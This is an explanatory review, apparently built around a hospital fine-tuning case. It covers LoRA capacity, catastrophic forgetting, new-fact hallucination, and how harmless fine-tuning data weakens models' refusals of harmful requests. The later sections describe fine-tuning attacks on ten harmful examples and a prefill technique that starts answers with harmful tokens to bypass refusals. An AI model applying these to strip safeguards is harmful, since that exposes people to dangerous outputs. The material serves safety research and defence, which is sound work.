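Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on two public datasets, one of general instructions and one of reasoning, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. At high ranks, the loss fell along almost the same curve as in full fine-tuning. At lower ranks, it followed that curve for a while and then fell more slowly, and the lower the rank, the earlier this happened.

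The company offers a rough way to estimate when an adapter will run out of capacity. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising typical training text takes at most about 1 bit per token. If the hospital's answers average 150 tokens, memorising its 3,600 pairs would take at most about 540,000 bits. A rank-16 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 44 million parameters, so it could store about 88 million bits, far more than the hospital needs. This estimate does not measure how quickly the model learns.

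LoRA matched full fine-tuning only when the adapter covered the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the parameters. Adapters on only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, did worse even with as many trainable parameters. In some experiments, large batches also reduced LoRA's performance more than that of full fine-tuning.

Biderman and colleagues report weaker results for LoRA, partly because they used a harder task. They trained Llama-2-7B on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, then tested it on 164 Python problems. After four epochs, LoRA solved 35.8% at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning achieved its best score, 49.7%, after eight epochs. By the rough count above, 73 million tokens would nearly fill a rank-16 adapter on a model of this size, so the two studies mostly agree.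 They also agree that LoRA falls behind on very large datasets. When Biderman and colleagues continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, LoRA reached only 22.4% even at rank 256, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning.

All of this concerns what the model learns. The "regret" in Thinking Machines' title refers to lost performance on the new task, and the experiments did not measure forgetting.

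### Old mechanisms and new ones

Fine-tuning might improve a model's performance by creating new mechanisms or by strengthening existing ones. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, examined this with a task in which the model reads which object is in each of seven boxes, then names the contents of one box. The original Llama-7B was right 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning, reached 82%, although their training data contained no problems about boxes.

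The researchers first located the parts of the original model that do this job, a circuit of 72 attention heads (small units that copy information from one token to another). To test the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every other head with its average. In the original model, the circuit still scored 66%. The same 72 heads scored 73% in the LoRA model and 72% in the fully fine-tuned one, both higher than the whole original model's score. According to the project's web page, Bau Lab's *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, one group of heads carries the object's identity and two other groups carry its position, both before and after fine-tuning.

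The paper's title slightly oversimplifies the result, though, because fine-tuning strengthened the old circuit and also added more heads to it. The old circuit accounts for less than half of the 16-point gain, and the larger circuits found in the arithmetic models have 175 heads and roughly contain the original one.

Jain et al. (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, reached a similar conclusion in controlled experiments. They found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a minimal change on top of them, which they call a wrapper. When they trained the model further on a task that needed a hidden capability, that capability returned within a few gradient steps. A low score after fine-tuning can therefore mean that the model has stopped using a skill it still has. This matters for repairing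 the model, but until it is repaired, users who need the skill still get bad answers.

Narrow training also changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, on text unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at the first five tokens. When they scaled up this average difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its training data, even when the prompt asked for a joke about a barista.

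An AI agent that could see these differences identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. The best agent that couldn't see them did so in 39%, even though it had 50 chances to question the models. Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting is the cause. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by always favouring baking. When they removed this constant bias, the loss rose on the training data, as expected, and fell on unrelated text in two of the three models.

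Their remedy was to mix ordinary web text into the training data. One web text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. The added web text also made some models learn the intended material less well, most clearly a small Llama. Broad chat training left little or no trace, and realistic training on a specialist field fell in between. A pharmacy dataset probably falls in between too.

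### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a network's loss of earlier skills as it learns something new. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models on five writing tasks in a row: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining and writing headlines. They used three epochs and a learning rate of 0.00002, without data from earlier tasks. The models got better at the new tasks. The table shows accuracy (%) on general tests before the first task and after the last, for models of about 7 billion parameters.

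| Model | Domain knowledge | Reasoning | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 29.4 → 24.8 | 52.8 → 47.8 | 38.3 → 31.6 |
| BLOOMZ | 33.1 → 25.6 | 59.2 → 49.2 | 48.8 → 33.1 |
| LLaMA | 37.3 → 24.1 | 58.7 → 40.4 | 41.4 → 27.6 |
| Alpaca | 39.3 → 29.9 | 60.1 → 53.7 | 44.5 → 37.6 |

The domain knowledge and reading tests offer four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. LLaMA finished at about that level on domain knowledge and not far above it on reading.

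Luo and colleagues also report that larger models forget more, but their results are weak evidence that size makes forgetting worse. The average relative loss of domain knowledge was 9.5% for the BLOOMZ model with 1.1 billion parameters and 18.4% for the one with 7.1 billion. The smaller model started at 27.2%, barely better than guessing, so it had almost no knowledge to lose. The researchers suggest that the larger models' stronger start may explain the pattern.

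The paper also concludes that earlier training on varied instructions protects a model, but only one of its two pairs of models supports this. Alpaca, which is LLaMA after such training, lost much less than LLaMA. BLOOMZ, which is BLOOM after such training, lost more than BLOOM, although it still finished slightly ahead on all three tests. The experiment also used only one order of tasks, and training on five tasks in a row is harsher than training on the hospital's one dataset.

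### How far LoRA protects old skills

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, where guessing would score about 33%. After training on the programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4% and the rank-64 LoRA model scored 50.9%. This comparison favors LoRA, because the rank-64 model had also learned less programming. At rank 256, however, LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning and still forgot less. Weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting, did not reduce forgetting.

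LoRA's advantage nearly vanished with mathematics. After 16 epochs, rank-256 LoRA scored 56.7% on the general tests and full fine-tuning scored 55.9%. Full fine-tuning balanced learning and forgetting slightly better and needed fewer epochs. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems written in English are closer to the pretraining data than code is. If so, data in an unusual format should cause more forgetting than ordinary prose.

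In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues looked for the cause in the weight matrices. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into separate directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix acts along it. Full fine-tuning barely changed the strongest directions, while LoRA often added strong new ones that resembled none of the originals. The researchers called these new directions intruder dimensions.

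The researchers tested whether the intruders cause forgetting by shrinking the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics with rank 256, this removed a third of the forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on text like the pretraining data, and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause and kept the rest of the model the same.

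LoRA's protection against forgetting also depends on its settings. In RoBERTa, a small language model, LoRA with a high learning rate caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. Fixing α at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank gave equal accuracy on the new task but more forgetting. The researchers then trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. The model lost earlier skills faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks, because every task added its own intruders. A hospital that retrains every quarter would do better to train a new adapter on the original downloaded model each time than to keep merging adapters into it.

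Newer results are just as mixed. In *Least but not Last* (2026), LoRA had a higher forgetting score than full fine-tuning in one comparison (6.62 against 5.30) and a lower one in another (0.43 against 2.69). Starting the adapters from middle-ranking directions of the original weights, instead of from zero, lowered the 6.62 score to about 2.1 and slightly improved accuracy on the new task. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA still made the model lose a substantial part of its earlier skills. Penalizing changes to the weights that matter most to those skills reduced this forgetting by about 4 percentage points. A stronger penalty reduced it further but slowed or reduced learning.

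In two other explanations for forgetting, the size of the weight change matters. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, analysed a simplified mathematical model in which forgetting sets in abruptly once the LoRA update passes a certain size. Li, Ding and colleagues, in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, linked forgetting to how sharply the loss rises when the weights move a little, and reduced forgetting by steering training towards weights where the loss rises less sharply. However, the experiments in the next part suggest that the size of the change alone is a poor predictor of forgetting.

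### Reinforcement learning and the KL divergence

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers, using the same prompts for both. They taught the model to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions or use tools, trained dozens of versions with different settings, and tested each on six unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning, the model reached similar scores on the new task but lost old skills, most sharply in mathematics.

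The researchers then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under both methods, and the best predictor they found was the KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one, measured on prompts from the new task. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models. To compare it with other candidates, they trained a much smaller network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothing. There the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation, while three measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. Some networks whose weights had moved only a short way forgot more than others whose weights had moved much further.

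Reinforcement learning can move a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, even when both make it equally accurate. Suppose the downloaded model answers a ward's question with A half the time, B a tenth of the time and C the rest, and only C is wrong. Reinforcement learning that rewards any acceptable answer can eliminate C and keep A and B in their old proportions, at 0.833 and 0.167. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the old one is log(1/0.6), or 0.511. If the pharmacist wrote B as the training answer, supervised fine-tuning pushes the probability of B towards 1, and the divergence approaches log(1/0.1), or 2.303. At that limit both models are always right, but supervised fine-tuning has moved the model more than four times as far.

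Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning of this kind ends at the nearest distribution that earns full reward. The proof uses the divergence in the same direction as the example, but the best predictor in the experiments was the divergence in the opposite direction, from the old model to the new. The two directions gave similar results in the small network (93% and 96%), so the mismatch is unresolved but minor.

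How much a model forgets depends on the answers it learns from, not the algorithm. When the small network was given supervised training on the correct labels closest to its existing predictions, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, a method that samples the model's own answers and trains only on the correct ones did about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that also used wrong answers, but took all its examples from outside the model, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

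The second method is the useful one for a hospital, which could ask the downloaded model each question several times, have a pharmacist pick an acceptable answer, and train on that answer. For questions the model never gets right, it could train on the pharmacist's own wording. This requires a lot of checking by people whose time is expensive. The finding is also consistent with the Thomson team's decision to leave out supervised fine-tuning because it made their models forget quickly.

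Estimating the divergence takes little compute and no data from the old tasks. The hospital samples answers to its own questions from the downloaded model, computes their log-probability under both the downloaded and fine-tuned models, and averages the difference. But there is no universally safe value, and Shenfeld and colleagues tested language models of only one size, so the estimate is most useful for comparing training runs on the same model and data.

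Reinforcement learning also needs very little capacity. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics even at rank 1. Each answer receives a single reward, which provides roughly one bit of information. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore supplies about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has around 3 million parameters.

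### Teaching new facts

Training on facts that are new to the model, such as the names of local protocols, brings a further risk. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how training on such facts affects those the model already knows. They had Google's PaLM 2-S answer short factual questions 170 times each, with varying prompts and some randomness, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

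The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than facts it had already partly learned. Its score on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, including the unknown examples in the training data barely lowered the score. The score dropped when training continued until the model had learned them too.

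In the most extreme case, where every training example was unknown to the model, it still correctly answered 95.6% of questions about the facts it had known best at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs. A model trained on facts it sometimes got right stayed at 97.5% on the same questions. Across all the training sets, each additional 10% of the data made up of unknown facts that the model had learned was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 0.8 points. The drop was about 0.3 points on kinds of question absent from the training data, so learning where an obscure place is can apparently make a model worse at saying who founded a company.

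Gekhman and colleagues' explanation is that training rewards the model for stating something it has no grounds for, so it learns to do the same with other questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes later work that points to a more specific mechanism, in which names learned as new answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. At the hospital, the name of a new protocol could then turn up in answers about other drugs.

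The evidence is limited because Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on questions with very short answers, and treated wrong answers as a sign of hallucination. But they cite a separate study with a different design whose results agree with theirs. They also report that Meta took care to match the instruction data for Llama 3 to what the model had already learned.

When half the questions in the training set were unknown to the model, replacing their answers with "I don't know" led the model to answer 58.7% of the test questions and get 61.8% of those right. Without the replacement, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. Out of 100 questions, the replacement reduced right answers from 43 to 36 and wrong answers from 57 to 22. Accuracy on the answered questions also held steady through long training.

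Before training, the hospital can use the sorting method by asking the downloaded model each question many times and setting aside those it never answers correctly. Stopping after two epochs limits the harm from training on these questions, but the model may not learn their answers, so retrieval is the better way to supply them.

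## How much does harmless training data weaken refusals?

A model also learns to refuse harmful requests before the developer downloads it, and fine-tuning can undo this much as it undoes other skills. This can happen even when the training data are harmless, meaning they contain no harmful requests or answers. Research papers usually call such data "benign".

### The first demonstration

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found the effect alongside their work on deliberate attacks. They fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service without seeing its weights. They then tested the models with 330 harmful instructions they had written, 30 for each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer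 from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that got a 5.

After training on just ten harmful requests with harmful answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, and Llama's from 0.3% to 50.0%. The researchers then trained fresh copies on three harmless datasets: Alpaca, the collection of everyday instructions mentioned earlier; Dolly, a similar collection from the software company Databricks; and LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images. They trained for one epoch, using full fine-tuning and the officially recommended settings for Llama. The table shows the harmfulness rate (%) before and after this training.

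| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3 → 16.1 | 5.5 → 31.8 |
| Dolly | 0.6 → 12.1 | 4.5 → 23.9 |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 0 → 18.8 | not tested |

These rises are much smaller than the ones from the attacks, but a company that fine-tunes on something like Dolly, unlike an attacker, has no reason to suspect that refusals have changed. In every run on harmless data, refusals weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other subjects. Qi and colleagues thought the providers' safety data might have covered those subjects less well, but they did not test this.

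The experiment covered two models and three datasets, all broad collections of instructions, so it could not show whether narrower data would have the same effect.

### 138 fine-tuned models

Cao and colleagues have since made the most thorough measurement, using the 288 harmful requests and the model judge described in the first section. They used LoRA to train seven ordinary chat models and one mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, on each of five harmless datasets. They trained each combination with three random seeds, which fix choices such as the order of the training examples, for a total of 120 fine-tuned models. Full fine-tuning of two of the models on three of the datasets produced another 18.

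The researchers call three of the datasets instruction-style: Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (programming instructions). The other two are task-style: GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). The table gives the harmful compliance rate (%) before fine-tuning and its average over the three LoRA runs on each dataset.

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
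|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 46.9 | 45.2 | 38.9 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 25.6 | 28.3 | 28.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 65.7 | 49.5 | 82.5 | 23.7 | 24.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 20.6 | 14.1 | 14.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 23.0 | 38.2 | 9.0 | 28.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 20.6 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 15.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
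| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 0.7 | 19.3 | 15.2 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Cao and colleagues count refusals as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points, which happened in 84 of the 138 fine-tuned models. That share depends heavily on which datasets they chose. Refusals weakened in all 18 fully fine-tuned models, which were trained only on instruction-style data. Among the LoRA runs, instruction-style data weakened refusals in 63 of 72 and task-style data in 3 of 48. In the seven ordinary models, Alpaca weakened them in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15.

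A model with weakened refusals can still refuse some harmful requests. After one run on Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B listed tools for scraping email addresses, which it would have declined to do before fine-tuning. But it still refused to explain how to steal personal information for fraud, and it advised against growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home. The judge saw only the beginning of each answer and counted it as compliance if it made a substantive attempt to help, even a partial one with disclaimers. The compliance rate therefore measures how often the model starts to help, not how dangerous its help would be.

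### The style of the data

The subject of the training data seems to matter less than what the assistant does in it. Fine-tuning on MedQA, which is full of drugs and diseases, did not affect refusals, while fine-tuning on Code-Alpaca, which is only about programming, raised Ministral's compliance from 24.3% to an average of 82.5%. A reasonable explanation is that instruction-style data shows the assistant always doing what people ask, across many kinds of requests, while task-style data shows it solving one kind of problem in one format. Five datasets are too few to confirm this, since they also differ in the length and variety of their answers.

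One exception is OLMo-2-13B, whose refusals were weaker after all three GSM8K runs and, on average, weaker than after training on Alpaca. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on GSM8K. The Llama result contradicts Cao and colleagues, whose three GSM8K runs on the same model all ended at 0.3%. Different training settings or tests could explain the difference. For now, a developer with task-style data has reason to be optimistic but still needs to test the model's refusals after training.

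Some of the damage to refusals reported after fine-tuning on narrow tasks may be measurement error. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on two datasets with one-letter or yes/no answers. Some of the models then replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, flagged many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by labeling incoherent answers separately.

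Other researchers have looked for more specific predictors than style. Cao and colleagues cite work that links the damage to harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, and to outliers within a harmless dataset. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues examine the similarity between the developer's data and the data the provider used to teach the model to refuse. This similarity could help the provider predict the damage, but most developers cannot measure it because providers rarely publish their safety data.

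### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and the amount of training

Full fine-tuning weakened refusals considerably more than LoRA did. Over the nine runs on instruction-style data, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance averaged 43.7% with LoRA and 75.6% with full fine-tuning. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 27.4% and 52.0%. The two judges agreed on 93.3% of the fully fine-tuned models' answers, which were less fluent, and 98.7% of the LoRA models' answers, but this difference is far too small to explain the gap in compliance.

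It is less clear that LoRA itself protects refusals. Cao and colleagues ran both methods for 200 steps but did not match the runs by how well the models had learned the data. Their adapters covered only the attention layers, and Thinking Machines found that such adapters learn less than ones that also cover the feed-forward layers. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from the LoRA models having learned less. A developer who follows the usual advice and puts adapters on every layer could see more damage than these LoRA figures suggest.

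The fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B's 74–83% compliance with harmful requests after training on Alpaca can't be fairly compared with the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues measured for Llama-2, so the gap doesn't show that newer models are more fragile. Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the worst possible grade, and they trained with batches of 128 examples instead of 8. When they tried smaller batches together with a higher learning rate, refusals generally weakened more.

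Most of the damage comes early in training. For each pair of model and dataset, Cao and colleagues saved checkpoints from one LoRA run. In the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusals, the median rise in harmful compliance was 9 points after 25 steps (200 examples), 18 points after 50 steps and 22 points at the end. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports damage after only 100 harmless examples and finds that LoRA's protection weakens as the amount of training grows. The hospital's 3,600 pairs are therefore more than enough to cause the problem, and a developer cannot rely on a small dataset to avoid it.

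More training does not always make a model less safe, though. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters for five epochs and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests after each epoch. When the training tasks had checkable answers, harmful responses generally became more common in the first two epochs and then less common. By the fifth epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training. A small Llama model was less safe on average, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer.

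This is awkward for the hospital, because two epochs was the best first guess for accuracy on short factual replies. But training longer would be a poor way to restore refusals. Qi and colleagues also found that extra epochs on Alpaca did not necessarily raise the harmfulness rate, but they suspected this was because the overfitted models had become worse at answering anything, including harmful requests.

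*Objective Matters* (2026) compares six training objectives and concludes that the choice makes little difference to safety in small training runs, but in larger ones it becomes a main influence on how well the model resists attacks.

An experiment in *Lost in Refusal* (2026) is evidence that the weakening of refusals depends on the direction in which training changes the weights, not only on the size of the change. The previous section described the same pattern for forgetting in general. The paper compares the change that fine-tuning made to a model's weights with two random changes of the same size. The fine-tuning change raised the rate of harmful answers in Korean by 14.1 points. One random change raised the rate by 0.3 points and the other lowered it by 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

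Applying only a quarter of the fine-tuning change still raised the rate of harmful answers by 4.0 points, with no detectable loss of quality on the task. In another run, the researchers trained a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya Global, to summarise news stories in one sentence. Its summaries improved by 8.2 points on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries, and its rate of harmful answers in Korean rose by 4.5 points. These experiments were exploratory and small, but they suggest that developers cannot assume refusals are intact because a model does well on its task.

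### The model and the seed

The same data weaken refusals much more in some models than in others. Averaged over the nine LoRA runs on instruction-style data, harmful compliance rose by 43 points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 9 in Gemma-3-12B. A model's compliance rate before fine-tuning does not predict the size of the increase. Llama and the mixture-of-experts Qwen model both started at 0.7%, the lowest rate of the eight models, yet the Qwen model's compliance rose by only 17 points. A developer therefore cannot tell from a provider's published safety score, however good, how well a model's refusals will survive fine-tuning.

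Harmless training data may weaken refusals less in larger models. Within the Qwen3 family, the average rise was 24 points at 8 billion parameters, 17 at 14 billion and 15 at 32 billion. However, the provider trained the two smaller models to imitate larger Qwen3 models, a method called distillation, and trained the largest one directly with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The differences may therefore reflect training history as well as size. Cao and colleagues also used one learning rate for every model, and the same rate may change a large model less than a small one.

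How much a dataset weakens refusals also depends on the model. Of the five datasets, Code-Alpaca weakened Ministral's refusals the most, but among the instruction-style sets it weakened OLMo's the least. A developer who knows that a certain kind of data is safe for one model therefore knows little about whether it is safe for another.

Chance also has a large effect. With the same model, data and settings, the three LoRA runs differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. The widest gap was in Qwen3-14B after Code-Alpaca, where two runs ended at 10.1% and 13.2% and the third at 35.8%. Full fine-tuning of Llama on Dolly varied even more, from 53.5% to 84.4%. A hospital that tests one training run and then retrains with a new seed has not tested the model it deploys. The tests themselves add noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and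 colleagues, 2025) found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up shifted the measured safety.

Of these influences, the style of the data made the largest and most consistent difference in Cao and colleagues' experiment. It largely determined whether refusals weakened at all, while the model, the method and the seed mostly affected how much they weakened. This ranking applies to the datasets and settings they tried, and it might well differ in a study with datasets that were more alike and a wider range of learning rates.

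### Customer messages and specialist models

Few companies fine-tune on anything like Alpaca. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh used 5,000 pairs of real customer support messages from a booking service, which is much closer to the data a company would have. They fine-tuned open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on three versions of the data: one with personal information removed, one with it left in, and one with it left in and the two speakers' roles swapped.

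They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a public collection of unsafe requests. Before fine-tuning, the models strongly refused 42.6% of the requests on average. Afterwards, the share fell to single digits, and many of the answers complied in harmful ways. Refusals weakened most when the training data contained personal information, and swapping the roles did not reliably restore them.

These results are worrying for the hospital because its data resemble booking messages more than exam questions. Ward staff ask for something in their own words and the pharmacist helps. However, the models strongly refused fewer than half of the requests to begin with, so their refusals were already unreliable. A fall in strong refusals also does not mean an equal rise in harmful compliance, because a model can decline weakly or change the subject. The figures are not comparable with the percentages from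 Cao and colleagues.

The reason personal information weakens refusals is uncertain. Chat models may learn in post-training to be careful with such details, so that fine-tuning on answers full of names and booking numbers trains directly against part of that caution. The hospital already has to remove patients' details for privacy, and this result is a second reason to do so thoroughly, whatever the cause.

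Results are more mixed for specialist models that people already use. In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) examined 100 models, including widely deployed medical and legal ones, and compared the fine-tuned ones with the models they came from. They found large changes in measured safety, but models frequently improved on some safety tests and got worse on others, and results differed substantially between tests.

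This is compatible with the results of Cao and colleagues, who measured only compliance with plainly harmful requests, and did so the same way throughout. But it means that "less safe after fine-tuning" is too simple a description of real specialist models. A medical model might refuse fewer requests about weapons but handle questions about overdoses better. Khan and colleagues conclude that safety tests of the original model are not enough, and that developers need to test the fine-tuned model in the setting where people will use it.

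*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for medical models. UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it was fine-tuned from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. For MedGemma, the effect depended on model size. Medical fine-tuning therefore doesn't always make a model less safe, but the developers used different data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate what made UltraMedical safer.

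### Larger models, other languages and reasoning

The evidence comes mostly from small and medium-sized models. Cao and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and Choudhari and Singh up to 8 billion, while the largest open-weight models have trillions. The downward trend within the Qwen3 family is encouraging, but it rests on three models and can't be safely extended to a model a hundred times larger.

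Cao and colleagues also trained only on English data. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports tests of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models trained on harmless data translated into nine languages. The results depended strongly on the languages of the training data and the harmful requests, and in some settings the compliance rate rose four-fold. Training in a language other than English sometimes pushed models towards refusing too much instead. A hospital whose patients write in several languages would learn little from an English test about how its model behaves in the others.

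The largest gap concerns models that reason step by step before answering, as many current ones do. Cao and colleagues tried their LoRA recipe on one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but left it out of their main results. Before fine-tuning, its final answers already complied with 44% of the harmful requests. After training on instruction-style data, it almost entirely stopped reasoning, so any change in compliance could have come from weaker refusals, the missing reasoning, or both. With reasoning switched on, the finished Thomson model passed nearly as many safety cases as the Qwen model it came from, which suggests that a reasoning model can keep most of its safety through extensive training. But Thomson's training recipe was very different from Cao and colleagues' and far more expensive.

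## Why do refusals weaken when the data contain nothing harmful?

Training on pharmacy questions can change a model's answers to other questions because the model uses the same weights for all of them. But this doesn't explain why fine-tuning weakens refusals when random weight changes of the same size don't. Researchers have proposed explanations, some about the model and some about the data.

### The first few words of an answer

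The simplest explanation is that refusing depends mostly on how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that post-training changes a model's probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of an answer and leaves later probabilities close to the base model's. When given the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 experiments, which Qi also led, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

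The Llama-2 base model, which nobody had trained to refuse, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of these instructions. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, the share fell to 2.1%. The base model had learned from pretraining that an apology like that usually leads into a refusal. Conversely, when they started the chat model's answers with the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful content in 51.5% of cases.

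Qi and colleagues explain the effect of harmless data by how chat models begin their replies. These models assign a very high probability to opening a reply to an ordinary request with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Answers in a task dataset usually omit such phrases, so their first word has a low probability. Training on them therefore produces a large gradient at that position, which is also where refusals begin. The researchers measured the gradients for a dataset of dialogue summaries and another of database queries, both harmless, and found them much larger at the first few tokens.

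Most of the rise in harmful answers also came when these gradients were largest. Ten steps on the summaries raised Llama-2's rate from 1.5% to 22.1%, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5%. For the database queries, the rate was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end. This timing fits the explanation but does not prove it, since almost everything changes fastest at the start of training.

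A better test is to hold the first tokens still and see whether refusals survive. Qi and colleagues did this with a modified loss:

L = − Σ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log(pₜ/p⁰ₜ))

Here p⁰ₜ is the probability that the downloaded model gave to token t, pₜ is the current probability, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The constant βₜ sets how strongly the loss restrains that token. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by

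wₜ = 2 / (1 + (pₜ/p⁰ₜ)^βₜ)

At the start, the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1, so training proceeds as usual. The weight shrinks as training raises the token's probability above its value in the downloaded model. If the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.50, the weight falls to 0.28 when β is 2, but only to 0.95 when β is 0.1. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful answers 1.5% of the time before training.

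| Training data | Harmful answers, ordinary loss (%) | Harmful answers, restrained loss (%) | Task score, ordinary loss | Task score, restrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

A weak restraint on every token did not protect refusals, and a strong one ruined performance on the task. It therefore matters which tokens are restrained, and this is the best evidence for the explanation. However, the evidence comes mainly from one old model, Llama-2, because Gemma-1.1-7B lost hardly any refusals under the ordinary loss and there was little damage to prevent. The Llama-2 results also complicate the pattern in the previous section, because training on summaries and database queries weakened the model's refusals even though both are narrow tasks.

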